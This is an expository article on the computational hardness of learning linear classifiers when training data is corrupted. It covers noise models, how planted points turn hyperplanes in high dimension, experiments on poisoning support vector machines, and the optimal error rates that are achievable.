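# Learning linear classifiers from corrupted training data: why it is computationally hard in high dimension

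## Linear classifiers and the ways training data can be corrupted

A linear classifier sorts points into two classes according to which side of a flat boundary they fall on. The boundary is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in d dimensions. Spam filters and credit scores have long worked this way, with each message or applicant represented as a list of d numbers. A learning algorithm chooses the hyperplane using training examples, which are points that already have labels.

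When an adversary controls some of the training examples, a learner with unlimited computing time can still keep its error close to the fraction the adversary controls. A learner that has to finish in reasonable time often does much worse. For several versions of the problem, researchers have proved that this is unavoidable under standard assumptions of complexity theory. The difficulty arises only in high dimension, since with two or three coordinates a computer can try every way a hyperplane can split the examples.

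### Halfspaces, margins and the support vector machine

A training example is a pair (x, y), where x is a point with d coordinates and the label y is +1 or −1. A halfspace is the rule that labels x by the sign of w·x + b. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, and b shifts the hyperplane away from the origin. A halfspace with b = 0 is called homogeneous. Many theorems cover only this case, which is less restrictive than it seems because appending a constant coordinate 1 to every point turns any halfspace into a homogeneous one, as Shen (2025) notes in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*. But the extra coordinate changes the distribution of the data, which matters when a theorem assumes, for example, that the points are Gaussian.

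If w has length 1, then y(w·x + b) is the distance of x from the hyperplane, with a minus sign when x lies on the wrong side. A sample has margin γ when this quantity is at least γ for every correctly labelled example. Multiplying all coordinates by ten multiplies γ by ten, so theorems about margins first fix the scale of the data, often by requiring all points to lie within distance 1 of the origin.

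Given separable data, the hard-margin support vector machine returns the separating hyperplane with the largest margin γ. To compute it, one drops the requirement that w has length 1 and instead requires y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 on every example. The nearest points then lie at distance 1/‖w‖ from the hyperplane, so maximising the margin means minimising ½‖w‖² under n linear constraints. Only the examples nearest to the hyperplane, called the support vectors, determine the solution. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) builds on this fact. For separable data, the expected error on a new point is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples, and d does not appear in the bound. With 10 support vectors expected among 1,000 examples, the bound is 1%. Relying on so few examples is a weakness when someone else supplies the data, because a few well-placed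 points can determine the hyperplane.

Real data are rarely separable, and Cortes and Vapnik extended the method to that case. The soft-margin machine gives each example a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0 and minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ,

where the constant C sets the price of violations. At the optimum each slack equals max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)), which is the hinge loss. It is zero for a point on the right side with room to spare and exceeds 1 for a misclassified point. The hinge loss is a convex surrogate loss: the machine minimises it in place of the number of mistakes, because convex functions have no false minima in which a search could get stuck. The price is that the loss grows without limit as a point moves further onto the wrong side.

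### Learning from clean data

The standard definition of success is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives n independent draws from an unknown distribution D over points, each correctly labeled by an unknown target halfspace, and outputs a rule. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule errs on at most an ε fraction of new points from D. The δ allows for an unlucky sample. A distribution-independent learner must succeed for every D, while a fixed-distribution learner needs to succeed only for one D, which it may know in advance. The learner is efficient if its running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and the other stated parameters.

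Halfspaces are easy to learn from uncorrupted data. Each example gives one inequality, y(w·x + b) ≥ 1, that is linear in the d + 1 unknowns, so linear programming can find a halfspace that fits the whole sample in polynomial time. With high probability, any halfspace that fits a sample of about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, has error at most ε. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) mentions the Perceptron as the other classical method. The Perceptron adds yx to w after each mistake, and on homogeneous data of length at most 1 with margin γ, it stops after at most 1/γ² corrections.

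A single wrong label can leave the linear program with no solution. The learner would then have to find which inequalities to drop. If 10 of 1,000 are bad, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose them.

### Five noise models on ten points

In a simple example, ten points lie on a line at −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The true halfspace labels negative numbers −1 and positive numbers +1, so the clean sample has margin 1 and its maximum-margin boundary is at 0. Each new point is equally likely to fall at any of the ten positions. The noise rate η is 0.2, so on average two of the ten examples are corrupted.

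The mildest model is random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with probability η. For example, the labels at −4 and 3 might flip. Flips at 1 and 2 would do more harm, because they would make the boundary appear to be further to the right. But with ten points and η = 0.2, the chance that exactly those two labels flip is 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 1 in 150.

Under Massart noise, an adversary chooses a separate flip probability for each point, up to a bound η below 1/2. For example, it can set the probability to 0.2 for the points 1 and 2 and to zero for all others, so the chance that exactly those two labels flip is 1 in 25. The learner does not know these probabilities, but each label is more likely to be right than wrong, so a majority vote over many draws at each point would recover the true halfspace.

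Adversarial label noise, also known as agnostic noise, removes that safeguard. Before the sample is drawn, the adversary may choose any labelling that differs from the true one on at most an η share of the distribution. In the example, it always labels 1 and 2 as −1. More data will not expose this, because a halfspace with its boundary at 2.5 fits all the labels perfectly. Many papers on agnostic learning do not assume a true halfspace. They allow any joint distribution of points and labels, and write opt for the lowest error that any halfspace achieves on it. In the example, opt is 0. In another version of the noise model, the adversary sees the sample before it changes labels. The preprint *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) reports that the two versions are equivalent up to polynomial factors in sample size and running time.

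Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, introduced malicious noise, which, unlike the models above, corrupts the points as well as the labels. Each example is selected independently with probability η, and the adversary may replace both its point and its label with anything. Suppose the examples at −4 and 3 are selected, and the adversary moves both to 100 with the label −1. The true rule, with w = 1 and b = 0, now has a hinge loss of 101 on each planted example. Every halfspace that classifies the eight clean points correctly has a total hinge loss of more than 10, while the constant rule w = 0, b = −1, which labels everything negative, has a total of 8. A soft-margin support vector machine will therefore misclassify at least one clean point, whatever the value of C. The two planted examples are easy to spot and remove on a line, but such examples are harder to detect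 when the points have many coordinates.

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, Kearns and Li described a malicious adversary that has unlimited computing power and knows the target, the distribution D and the internal state of the learning algorithm. They assumed such a strong adversary because a hardware fault or a bad transmission line can corrupt data in ways that follow no convenient distribution. It also seemed odd to require algorithms to work for every D while assuming that the errors take a convenient form. They quoted Valiant's suspicion that learning under such noise might be "only feasible with very low error rates".

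The malicious adversary cannot choose which examples it gets to replace. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002; conference version 1999) removed that limit too. Its nasty adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. In the ten-point sample, it would replace the points at 1 and 2 with two points at 2.9 labeled −1. The sample is then perfectly separable again and nothing in it looks odd, but the widest-margin boundary has moved from 0 to 2.95. Other authors call this noise model strong or bounded contamination. In the original definition, the number of replacements follows a binomial distribution, while Shen lets the adversary replace exactly an η fraction. The difference is small for large samples. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.1, the binomial count has mean 1,000 and standard deviation 30.

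### How the models compare

Random flips are a special case of Massart noise, which is a special case of adversarial label noise. The nasty adversary can imitate all the others at the same η. Ranking malicious noise above adversarial label noise is doubtful. A malicious adversary can put points where no clean point would fall, but it cannot make the correct labels at 1 and 2 disappear from a large sample, as the label adversary can. With unlimited computing time, the label adversary does more damage at equal η, according to the optimal error rates that Blanc gives. Malicious noise is usually ranked higher because efficient algorithms have done better against adversarial labels, where the learner can at least trust the positions of the points.

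Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that how much worse nasty noise is than malicious noise depends on what the learner has to know about D. They convert any efficient distribution-independent learner that reaches error ε under malicious noise into an efficient learner whose error under nasty noise is at most 1.01(ε(1 − η) + η). The conversion works because deleting clean examples amounts to sampling from a different distribution, which a distribution-independent learner has to handle anyway. The learner can be wrong on the deleted part, which accounts for the added η.

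This argument fails for a fixed distribution. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), then for any constant r there is a class of rules on uniformly distributed data that an efficient algorithm learns under malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The class hides a cryptographic key in the labels and does not consist of halfspaces, and Blanc and colleagues call it artificial. They also show that the gap shrinks to a factor of about two for any learner whose output does not change when the contradictory pair (x, +1) and (x, −1) is added to its sample. Against such a learner, a malicious adversary needs two corruptions to replace a clean example, one to cancel it by adding the same point with the opposite label and one to add a new example, while a nasty adversary needs only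 one.

### Terms that are easily confused

All the models above concern corrupted training data. Research on adversarial examples instead assumes that the training data is clean and that an attacker shifts a test input slightly so that the trained classifier mislabels it. A halfspace with margin γ on clean points resists every test-time shift shorter than γ. This margin doesn't protect against planted training points, because they are added before the halfspace is learned. Experiments with planted training points are called data poisoning.

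Clean error is the probability of a mistake on a fresh, uncorrupted example, while corrupted error is the rate of disagreement with the labels that the adversary supplies. When the adversary changed the labels at 1 and 2, the halfspace with its boundary at 2.5 had corrupted error 0 and clean error 0.2, while the true halfspace had corrupted error 0.2 and clean error 0. Under label noise at rate η, the two errors of a rule never differ by more than η. Kearns and Li insisted that a learner should not have to "fit the noise", and work on malicious and nasty noise follows them in measuring clean error. The agnostic literature often measures corrupted error and compares it with opt, so a bound from one literature must be converted before it can be compared with a bound from the other.

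Learners also differ in the form of their output. A proper learner of halfspaces must return a halfspace, whereas an improper one may return any rule that a computer can evaluate efficiently. For example, Blanc gets optimal error under malicious noise with a majority vote over seven halfspaces, which is generally not a halfspace itself. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, by Pitt and Valiant, shows that the form of the output can determine whether efficient learning is possible, even with clean data. Its example is Boolean threshold functions, which are halfspaces on 0–1 points whose weights are all 0 or 1. No efficient learner can always return a good rule with such weights unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP. If the learner may use arbitrary weights, linear programming finds a good rule efficiently.

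### What counts as evidence of hardness

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Almost nobody expects such algorithms to exist. Kearns and Li used this kind of argument for monomials, which are rules such as "x₁ and not x₄". They showed that an efficient learner that outputs monomials and tolerates close to the highest possible rate of malicious noise would give a better approximation algorithm for set cover, the NP-hard problem of covering a collection of items with as few given sets as possible. NP-hardness concerns worst-case inputs, which may not resemble any that occur in practice. In learning, it also tends to apply only to proper learners, because the solution to the other problem is extracted in the proof from the rule that the learner returns.

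Average-case and cryptographic assumptions are assumptions that random instances of some problem are hard. One such problem is learning with errors (LWE), which is to distinguish noisy linear equations modulo a number q from equations with random right-hand sides. These assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP, and the evidence for them is that years of attacks have failed. However, they can be used to prove hardness even for improper learners, which may output any prediction rule, not just a linear classifier. If no efficient test can distinguish the labels from random ones, then no efficient algorithm can find a rule of any form that predicts them well, because that rule would itself be such a test.

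Lower bounds for statistical query (SQ) algorithms need no unproven assumption, but they apply only to that class of algorithms. An SQ algorithm chooses a function of (x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the distribution, correct up to a tolerance τ, but never sees individual examples. About 1/τ² examples are enough to estimate such an average. An SQ lower bound shows that every algorithm of this type needs either a huge number of queries or a tiny τ. Most standard methods are of this type, including gradient descent on an average loss and outlier filters based on the covariance of the data. Gaussian elimination is an exception, and it learns parity functions (whether a hidden subset of the bits has an odd sum) from clean data in polynomial time, although every SQ algorithm for that task needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

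## How a few training points can turn a hyperplane in high dimension

With thousands of coordinates, a planted point can turn the hyperplane without lying far from the other points, unlike the two at 100 in the ten-point example. It can have exactly the same length as a typical clean point and still pull the hyperplane a hundred times as hard in one direction as a clean point does.

### Length and projection

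The coordinates of a standard Gaussian point in d dimensions are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1. The point's squared length is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so its length is close to √d. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.7 when d is large. At d = 10,000, nearly every point has a length between 98 and 102.

If u is a unit vector chosen before the point x is drawn, the projection u·x is a normal variable with variance 1, however large d is. Only about one point in 16,000 has a projection larger than 4 in absolute value. When d = 10,000, a typical point has length 100, but almost none of that length is along u because it is spread over 10,000 directions.

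An adversary can put all of a point's length in the direction of one unit vector u. The point √d·u has an ordinary length, but at d = 10,000 its projection on u is 100 standard deviations from the mean. If the adversary chooses u so that every coordinate of the point is +1 or −1, no single coordinate looks unusual either. If a fraction η of the sample sits at this point, the sample average moves by η√d. With η = 5%, that is 0.09 when d = 3 and 5 when d = 10,000. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use this example to explain why a learner in high dimension cannot find the harmful points by inspecting them one at a time.

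### A worked example with averages

The simplest linear classifier to analyse is the homogeneous halfspace whose normal vector w is the average of y·x over the training sample. Suppose both labels are equally likely and x is Gaussian with identity covariance and mean yμ, where μ has length 2. Then y·x has mean μ, so a very large clean sample gives w = μ.

On a fresh clean example, y(w·x) is normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖. The rule errs when this number is negative, so its clean error is Φ(−w·μ/‖w‖), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For w = μ the clean error is Φ(−2), or 2.3%, because the two classes overlap slightly. No halfspace has a lower clean error, so this is also opt.

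Now let an adversary replace 5% of the examples with ones for which y·x = √d·u, where u is orthogonal to μ. The average becomes

w = 0.95μ + 0.05√d·u,

and the clean error becomes Φ(−3.8/√(3.61 + 0.0025d)). The last column of the table gives the second moment along u, which is the average of (u·x)² over the sample. It would be 1 without corruption.

| d | Length of a planted point | Shift of the average along u | Clean error | Second moment along u |
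|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.7% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1.6 | 6.2% | 51 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5 | 24% | 501 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 47% | 50,001 |

At d = 100, the planted part of w has length 0.5, against 1.9 for the part along μ, so it has little effect. At d = 10,000, it has length 5 and turns the hyperplane by about 69 degrees. Testing for length would not identify the corrupted points, because the clean points also have length about 100. More data would not help either, because it reduces the random error of the average, which is about √(d/n), but leaves 5% of the examples corrupted.

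Pointing the planted vectors y·x along −μ can do more harm than pointing them in the orthogonal direction. With the vectors along −μ, w becomes (0.95 − 0.025√d)μ. The classifier is unchanged when d is below 1,444, but above that w changes sign and the rule misclassifies 97.7% of fresh examples.

An adversary that can only flip labels has far less power here. Flipping an example's label reverses y·x, and the adversary will pick the examples that lie furthest out in its chosen direction, but clean points do not lie very far out in any fixed direction. The top 5% of a standard normal distribution average 2.06, so flipping those labels moves w by 2 × 0.05 × 2.06, or about 0.21, besides shrinking the contribution of μ, which is harmless. Whichever 5% of the labels the adversary flips, the clean error of the averaging rule stays below 2.4% in any dimension, if n is much larger than d. The damage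 in the table therefore comes from the adversary's control over the points.

### Medians do not solve the problem, but the variance gives it away

Taking the median of each coordinate can leave a large error in high dimension, even though the median is the standard remedy for outliers on a line. Suppose the clean points are standard Gaussian and 5% of the sample sits at (1, 1, …, 1), which has length √d. The median of each coordinate moves from 0 to 0.066, because 0.5/0.95 of the clean points must now lie below it. The same shift occurs in all d coordinates, so the total error is 0.066√d. At d = 10,000 this is 6.6, which is worse than the average's error of 5. Diakonikolas and Kane report that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the sample, can also be off by order η√d.

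Anyone who knows u can see the corruption immediately, because at d = 10,000 the second moment along u is about 500 instead of 1. In general, as Diakonikolas and Kane point out, a fraction η of outliers can move the average by δ only if their projections average at least δ/η, which adds at least δ²/η to the second moment. With δ = 5 and η = 0.05, that is 500. Planted points in random directions add little variance along any one direction, but they also cancel out in the average, so a learner can leave them in.

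The learner can look for u by computing the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is the direction of largest variance and can be found in polynomial time. Outlier removal by variance starts from this direction. A large variance there reveals corruption only because the clean variance is known to be 1 in every direction. If clean data could have a variance of 500 in some direction, a measured variance of 500 would not show that the data were corrupted, and discarding the points responsible could remove good data.

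### How far planted points can move a support vector machine

A support vector machine does not simply average its examples, but its w is still a weighted sum of them. A convenient form of the soft-margin objective is the one in Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, which for a homogeneous halfspace reads

(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ).

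This is the support vector machine of Cortes and Vapnik with C = 1/(λn). A larger λ means stronger regularisation, which penalises a long w more heavily.

The hinge loss of a misclassified point grows without limit, but its slope does not. As a function of w, the loss of example i has slope −yᵢxᵢ where yᵢ w·xᵢ is below 1 and slope zero where it is above 1. At the corner, any value between the two counts as a slope. All slopes must cancel at the minimum, which gives the stationarity condition

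λw = (1/n) Σ aᵢyᵢxᵢ, with every aᵢ between 0 and 1.

So no example contributes more than ‖xᵢ‖/n to λw, however badly the machine misclassifies it.

Suppose that ηn of the examples are planted and have length at most R. Their slopes add up to a vector of length at most ηR. At the minimum of the full objective, the rest of the objective must have an equal and opposite slope. But the rest contains the term (λ/2)‖w‖², so its slope increases by at least λ for every unit of distance from its own minimum. The two minima therefore lie at most ηR/λ apart:

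‖w(with planted points) − w(without them)‖ ≤ ηR/λ.

Both machines use the same C here. If the planted points replace clean examples that also have length at most R, the argument applies twice and the bound doubles.

With R = √d, the bound is η√d/λ, which is the shift of the average divided by λ. Scaling all points down to length 1 removes √d from the formula, but it also divides the distance between the class means by √d, so the learner gains nothing. Raising λ lowers the bound but also shortens the useful part of w, since the stationarity condition implies that ‖w‖ is at most R/λ on any data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), which certifies learners against an adversary that reacts to each update, confines its parameters to the ball of this radius, for points of length at most 1.

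The actual shift in w is often smaller than ηR/λ. As w turns towards u, clean examples with large projections on u begin to incur losses, and the slopes of those losses push w back. The averaging rule lacks this correction. The bound also applies to the shift in w rather than to the error, and a shift that is small compared with ‖w‖ may not change any predictions.

Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, uses the same optimality condition and finds the same gap between planted points and flipped labels. He scales the data so that no point is longer than 1. The sum of k planted vectors can then have length k, because they may all point the same way. If the adversary can only flip labels and the points come from a log-concave distribution with equal variance in all directions, the sum has length at most about k/√d, even when the adversary chooses which labels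 to flip. Under further conditions on the clean data, hinge-loss minimisation with margin γ therefore tolerates a fraction of planted points proportional to γ, and a constant fraction of flipped labels if γ is at least a suitable constant divided by √d.

### Why one point can break a hard-margin machine

The hard-margin machine corresponds to an unlimited C, or λ = 0, so the weight of a single example has no upper bound.

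If the sample is large compared with d, the likely failure is that no halfspace fits every example. Adding one copy of a clean point with the opposite label is enough to cause this. If the sample remains separable after an example is planted, that example does little harm, because any halfspace that fits so many clean examples has a low clean error.

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, that guarantee is gone, and a single point can ruin the classifier without making the constraints contradictory. Some direction u is then orthogonal to every clean training point. Suppose the adversary adds the point r·u with label +1. The constraint for this point is w·u ≥ 1/r, and no clean example has anything to do with u, so the new solution is exactly

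w = w(clean) + u/r.

Fresh clean points do vary along u. In the Gaussian example, if u is also orthogonal to μ, their projections on u are unrelated to their labels. As r shrinks, the second term dominates the first and the clean error approaches 50%. The harmful point here is very short and close to the hyperplane, whereas a soft-margin machine is vulnerable mainly to long points. Slack variables remove the danger from short points because, with a finite C, a point of length r can move w by at most Cr.

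### Experiments on real data

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, measured how much harm a single well-chosen training point can do. They trained linear support vector machines (C = 1) to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0, using samples of 100 MNIST images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They then took an image of one digit, labeled it as the other, and altered it step by step to increase the hinge loss on 500 further images. In the runs they show, one such image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Before it was altered, the mislabeled image did much less harm.

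The influence bound allows an effect this large. For one planted point it equals C·R, and an image with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to 28. Biggio and colleagues had to limit how far the planted point could move from the data, because for a linear machine the damage kept growing with distance.

These were selected runs on very small samples. In further runs with more planted points and freshly drawn samples, the error rose steadily with the share of planted points but varied a lot from run to run. Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the training data and controls the labels of the points it adds. They called the first assumption generally unrealistic and noted that the second may fail where trusted people assign the labels, as the users of a spam filter do.

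Suya and colleagues object that many early tests used very small datasets, such as heavily subsampled MNIST, and did not compare different attacks. They ran several of the strongest known attacks against an undefended linear machine on larger datasets, adding planted points equal to 3% of the clean sample. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points on the digit pairs 1–7 and 6–9, by about 9 points on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish images, and by more than 30 on the Enron collection of emails. They argue that attacks do less damage when the classes are far apart and vary little along the direction that separates them, and when the permitted planted points cannot lie far out in that direction. This fits the Gaussian calculation, in which the damage depends on how far out planted points can lie compared with the distance between the class means.

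Dimension also contributes to these differences. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, raised the error on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 23% by adding 3% poisoned data, even though a filter first removed points far from their class centre. They attribute this to the many dimensions and irrelevant features of the text data. Ding, Yang and Huang (2021), in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, argue that the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary, matters rather than the number of coordinates. The two are equal in the Gaussian example.

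Random errors do much less harm than chosen ones. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) gave randomly selected MNIST images a random wrong label. The accuracy of a linear support vector machine fell from 84.0% to 81.3% with 5% of the labels wrong, and to 79.1% with 20% wrong. Their task had ten classes and 8,000 training images, so these figures can't be compared directly with those of Biggio and colleagues.

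An adversary targeting a single test point may need to change very few training labels. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) describe a handwritten 0 that a halfspace can classify as a 4 after two of several thousand training labels are changed, though a particular training method might not produce that halfspace. They also prove that deciding whether fewer than a given number of changes would suffice is NP-complete.

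### A different argument, about the sample as a whole

Another theorem linking poisoning to high-dimensional geometry is easy to confuse with the √d argument. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) treats the entire training sample as a single point with n coordinates, one for each example. The distance between two samples is the number of examples in which they differ. The relevant dimension is therefore n, and the theorem holds even when every example is a single number.

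A comparison with coin tosses explains the idea. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of at most 4,884 heads is about 1%. Yet 99% of all sequences have no more than 5,116 heads, so an adversary can turn nearly any sequence into one of the rare ones by changing at most 232 tosses. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the fact that every event behaves in this way when the coordinates are independent. If an event has probability δ, then all but a fraction δ′ of samples lie within

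√(n ln(1/(δδ′)))

changes of it.

Now let the event be that the learner returns a rule with error above ε, which happens by chance with probability δ on clean data. An adversary that sees the whole sample can raise this probability to at least 1 − δ′ by replacing that many examples, each with a correctly labelled example that could have occurred naturally. With n = 10,000 and δ = δ′ = 1%, it needs about 303 replacements, or 3% of the sample. With a million examples, it needs to replace 0.3%. The event can also be a mistake on one particular test point. The theorem covers every deterministic learner, efficient or not. Its proof shows only that suitable replacements exist, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time versions of such attacks.

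The result poses a limited threat to learners with plenty of data, because the adversary can only cause failures that already occur by chance, and serious failures are extremely rare on large clean samples. When a halfspace fits the sample, the probability that its error exceeds a fixed level falls exponentially with n. If δ is e^(−0.01n), for example, the formula gives at least √0.01·n, so the guaranteed attack needs a tenth of the sample or more. Mahloujifar and colleagues thus show that a few replacements can cause failures that were already fairly likely, such as a mistake on a test point that the learner sometimes gets wrong anyway, but not that a small corrupted fraction must raise the clean error from 2% to 24%, as it does for the averaging rule at d = 10,000.

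## What a learner with unlimited computing time can achieve

When 5% of the training examples were replaced, the averaging rule had a clean error of 24% at d = 10,000. A learner with unlimited time can do much better from the same sample by searching all halfspaces for one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. The clean error of that halfspace is at most a small multiple of η, whatever the dimension.

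### Choosing the halfspace with the fewest disagreements

Suppose a nasty adversary replaces ηn of the n examples. The true halfspace correctly labels the remaining clean examples, so it disagrees with at most ηn labels, and the chosen halfspace cannot disagree with more than that. In the worst case, all of the chosen halfspace's disagreements are on clean examples, and it also misclassifies all ηn clean examples that the adversary removed. It therefore makes at most 2ηn mistakes on the n original examples. Bshouty and colleagues proved this bound when they introduced nasty noise.

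In the ten-point sample, the adversary can reach a clean error of 2η by replacing the examples at 1 and 2 with two at 4.5 labelled −1. The true boundary at 0 now disagrees with two labels. A boundary at 4.7 also disagrees with two, those of the examples at 3 and 4. No halfspace disagrees with fewer, so the learner may return the boundary at 4.7. That boundary misclassifies new points at 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is a clean error of 40% for η = 20%.

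A malicious adversary cannot choose which clean examples to replace, so the remaining (1 − η)n are a random sample from D. The chosen halfspace again has at most ηn disagreements. Even if all of them are on clean examples, its error rate on those examples is at most η/(1 − η), which is 11.1% at η = 10%.

These counts apply to the training sample, but a bound based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension extends them to fresh examples. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces in d dimensions, it is d + 1. A standard theorem, which Blanc also uses, shows that if n is at least a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/ε², then with probability 1 − δ every halfspace has a clean error at most ε above its error rate on the clean sample. The number of examples the learner needs therefore grows linearly with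 the dimension, but the error it can reach does not depend on the dimension.

The same counting argument applies to the Gaussian example, where the best halfspace errs on 2.3% of clean points. With a random 5% of the examples replaced, the halfspace with the fewest disagreements has a clean error of at most 2.3% + 5/95, or about 7.5%, given enough data. This bound also holds at d = 1,000,000, where the averaging rule's error reached 47%. A planted point of length √d can shift an average a lot, but it can add only one disagreement wherever it lies.

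Added points with correct labels do not weaken the guarantee for this kind of learner. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) let an adversary look at n clean examples and add any number of further points, each labelled by the true rule. A learner that returns any rule in the class consistent with the whole sample is still guaranteed an expected error of order (d/n)·log(n/d), because the n clean examples remain in the sample and the theorem above holds for every rule simultaneously. Some learners that do better on clean data are more fragile. The paper describes a class of VC dimension 1 on which n added points force one such learner, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, to an expected error of 1/4.

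### How long the search takes

Infinitely many halfspaces exist, but they can label n training points in only finitely many ways, and a learner can list all of these labelings. Any hyperplane can be shifted until it touches a training point, then rotated about the points it already touches until it meets another, and so on until it touches d of them. Unless the points are specially aligned, d points fix a hyperplane in d dimensions. No training point crosses the hyperplane during these moves, so all the points it doesn't touch keep their labels. A slight tilt can put each of the d touching points on either side.

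The learner therefore only needs to try every hyperplane through d training points, with both choices of positive side and all 2ᵈ labellings of the points on it. The number of such hyperplanes is the number of ways to choose d examples from n, which grows like nᵈ when d is fixed. Counting each candidate's disagreements takes about nd steps.

In two dimensions, 1,000 examples give 499,500 lines and about four million candidate classifiers, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds. In ten dimensions, they give 2.6 × 10²³ hyperplanes, which would take more than 8,000 years to check at a trillion per second. In 100 dimensions, they give about 10¹⁴⁰. A learner also needs more examples as the dimension grows, and with ten examples per dimension, each added dimension multiplies the number of hyperplanes by about 26.

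The slowness of this search does not rule out a faster method. Bshouty and colleagues said only that their general learner "may not be efficient". Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, recall a stronger result: finding the halfspace that disagrees with the fewest training examples is NP-hard in the worst case. A learner might still reach a low clean error in some other way. Some classes of rules do have efficient learners. Kearns and Li gave one for symmetric functions, whose value depends only on how many input bits are 1, and it tolerates as much malicious noise as any algorithm can.

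### A floor that no learner can beat

An adversary can make two different targets produce the same data, and then the learner cannot determine which one is true, however much data or computing time it has. Kearns and Li used this idea, which they called the "method of induced distributions", to prove a limit on how much malicious noise any algorithm can tolerate.

An example with two points on a line shows this. Let D put probability 1/9 on the point 1 and 8/9 on the point 2. Target A has its boundary at 0 and labels both points +1, while target B has its boundary at 1.5 and labels the point 1 as −1 and the point 2 as +1. At η = 10%, a sample of 1,000 contains about 900 clean examples, about 100 of them at 1. The adversary uses its 100 examples to add copies of the point 1 with the wrong label. Under either target, the learner then receives about 800 examples at 2 labelled +1, 100 at 1 labelled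 +1 and 100 at 1 labelled −1. Whichever label its rule gives to the point 1, that label is wrong under one of the two targets, where the rule's clean error is 1/9, or 11.1%.

In general, the adversary can balance the labels on a region of probability p if η ≥ (1 − η)p, so it can hide a difference of p = η/(1 − η). This equals the upper bound from counting disagreements, so the bound is tight for deterministic rules. A learner can therefore guarantee a clean error of ε in the worst case only if η is at most about ε/(1 + ε), which is 0.99% for a target of 1%.

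A nasty adversary can hide a larger difference. Suppose η is 10% and D puts 20% of its probability on the point 1. A sample of 1,000 then has about 200 examples at that point, and by flipping the labels of 100 of them the adversary makes the sample look the same under both targets. A deterministic rule therefore has an error of 20%, or 2η, under one of the targets.

A randomised rule can toss a coin at the disputed point, which makes its clean error, averaged over the tosses, p/2 under both targets. No rule can do better under both, because its errors under the two targets add up to at least p. Researchers did not know for a long time whether a learner could always reach this level under malicious noise. A 1999 algorithm with a reasonable sample size reached only 6/7 of the deterministic error. Blanc's algorithm, in an April 2026 preprint, reaches the p/2 level with O(1/ε) calls to a subroutine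 that minimises disagreements. It keeps a weighted collection of halfspaces, uses the subroutine to find a possible target on which its current rule would do badly, and gives that halfspace more weight. The table gives the best achievable errors, up to an excess ε that shrinks as the sample grows.

| Noise model | Deterministic rule | At η = 10% | Randomised rule | At η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
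| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | 11.1% | η/(2(1 − η)) | 5.6% |
| Nasty, D unknown | 2η | 20% | 3η/2 | 15% |
| Nasty, D known | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |
| Adversarial labels | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |

The values in the deterministic column depend on a distribution in which a single point has high probability. When no point has much probability, as with Gaussian data, Blanc can convert a randomised rule into a deterministic one with nearly the same error. However, no mixture of halfspaces reaches the randomised values for every class and distribution, so the learner has to mix majority votes instead.

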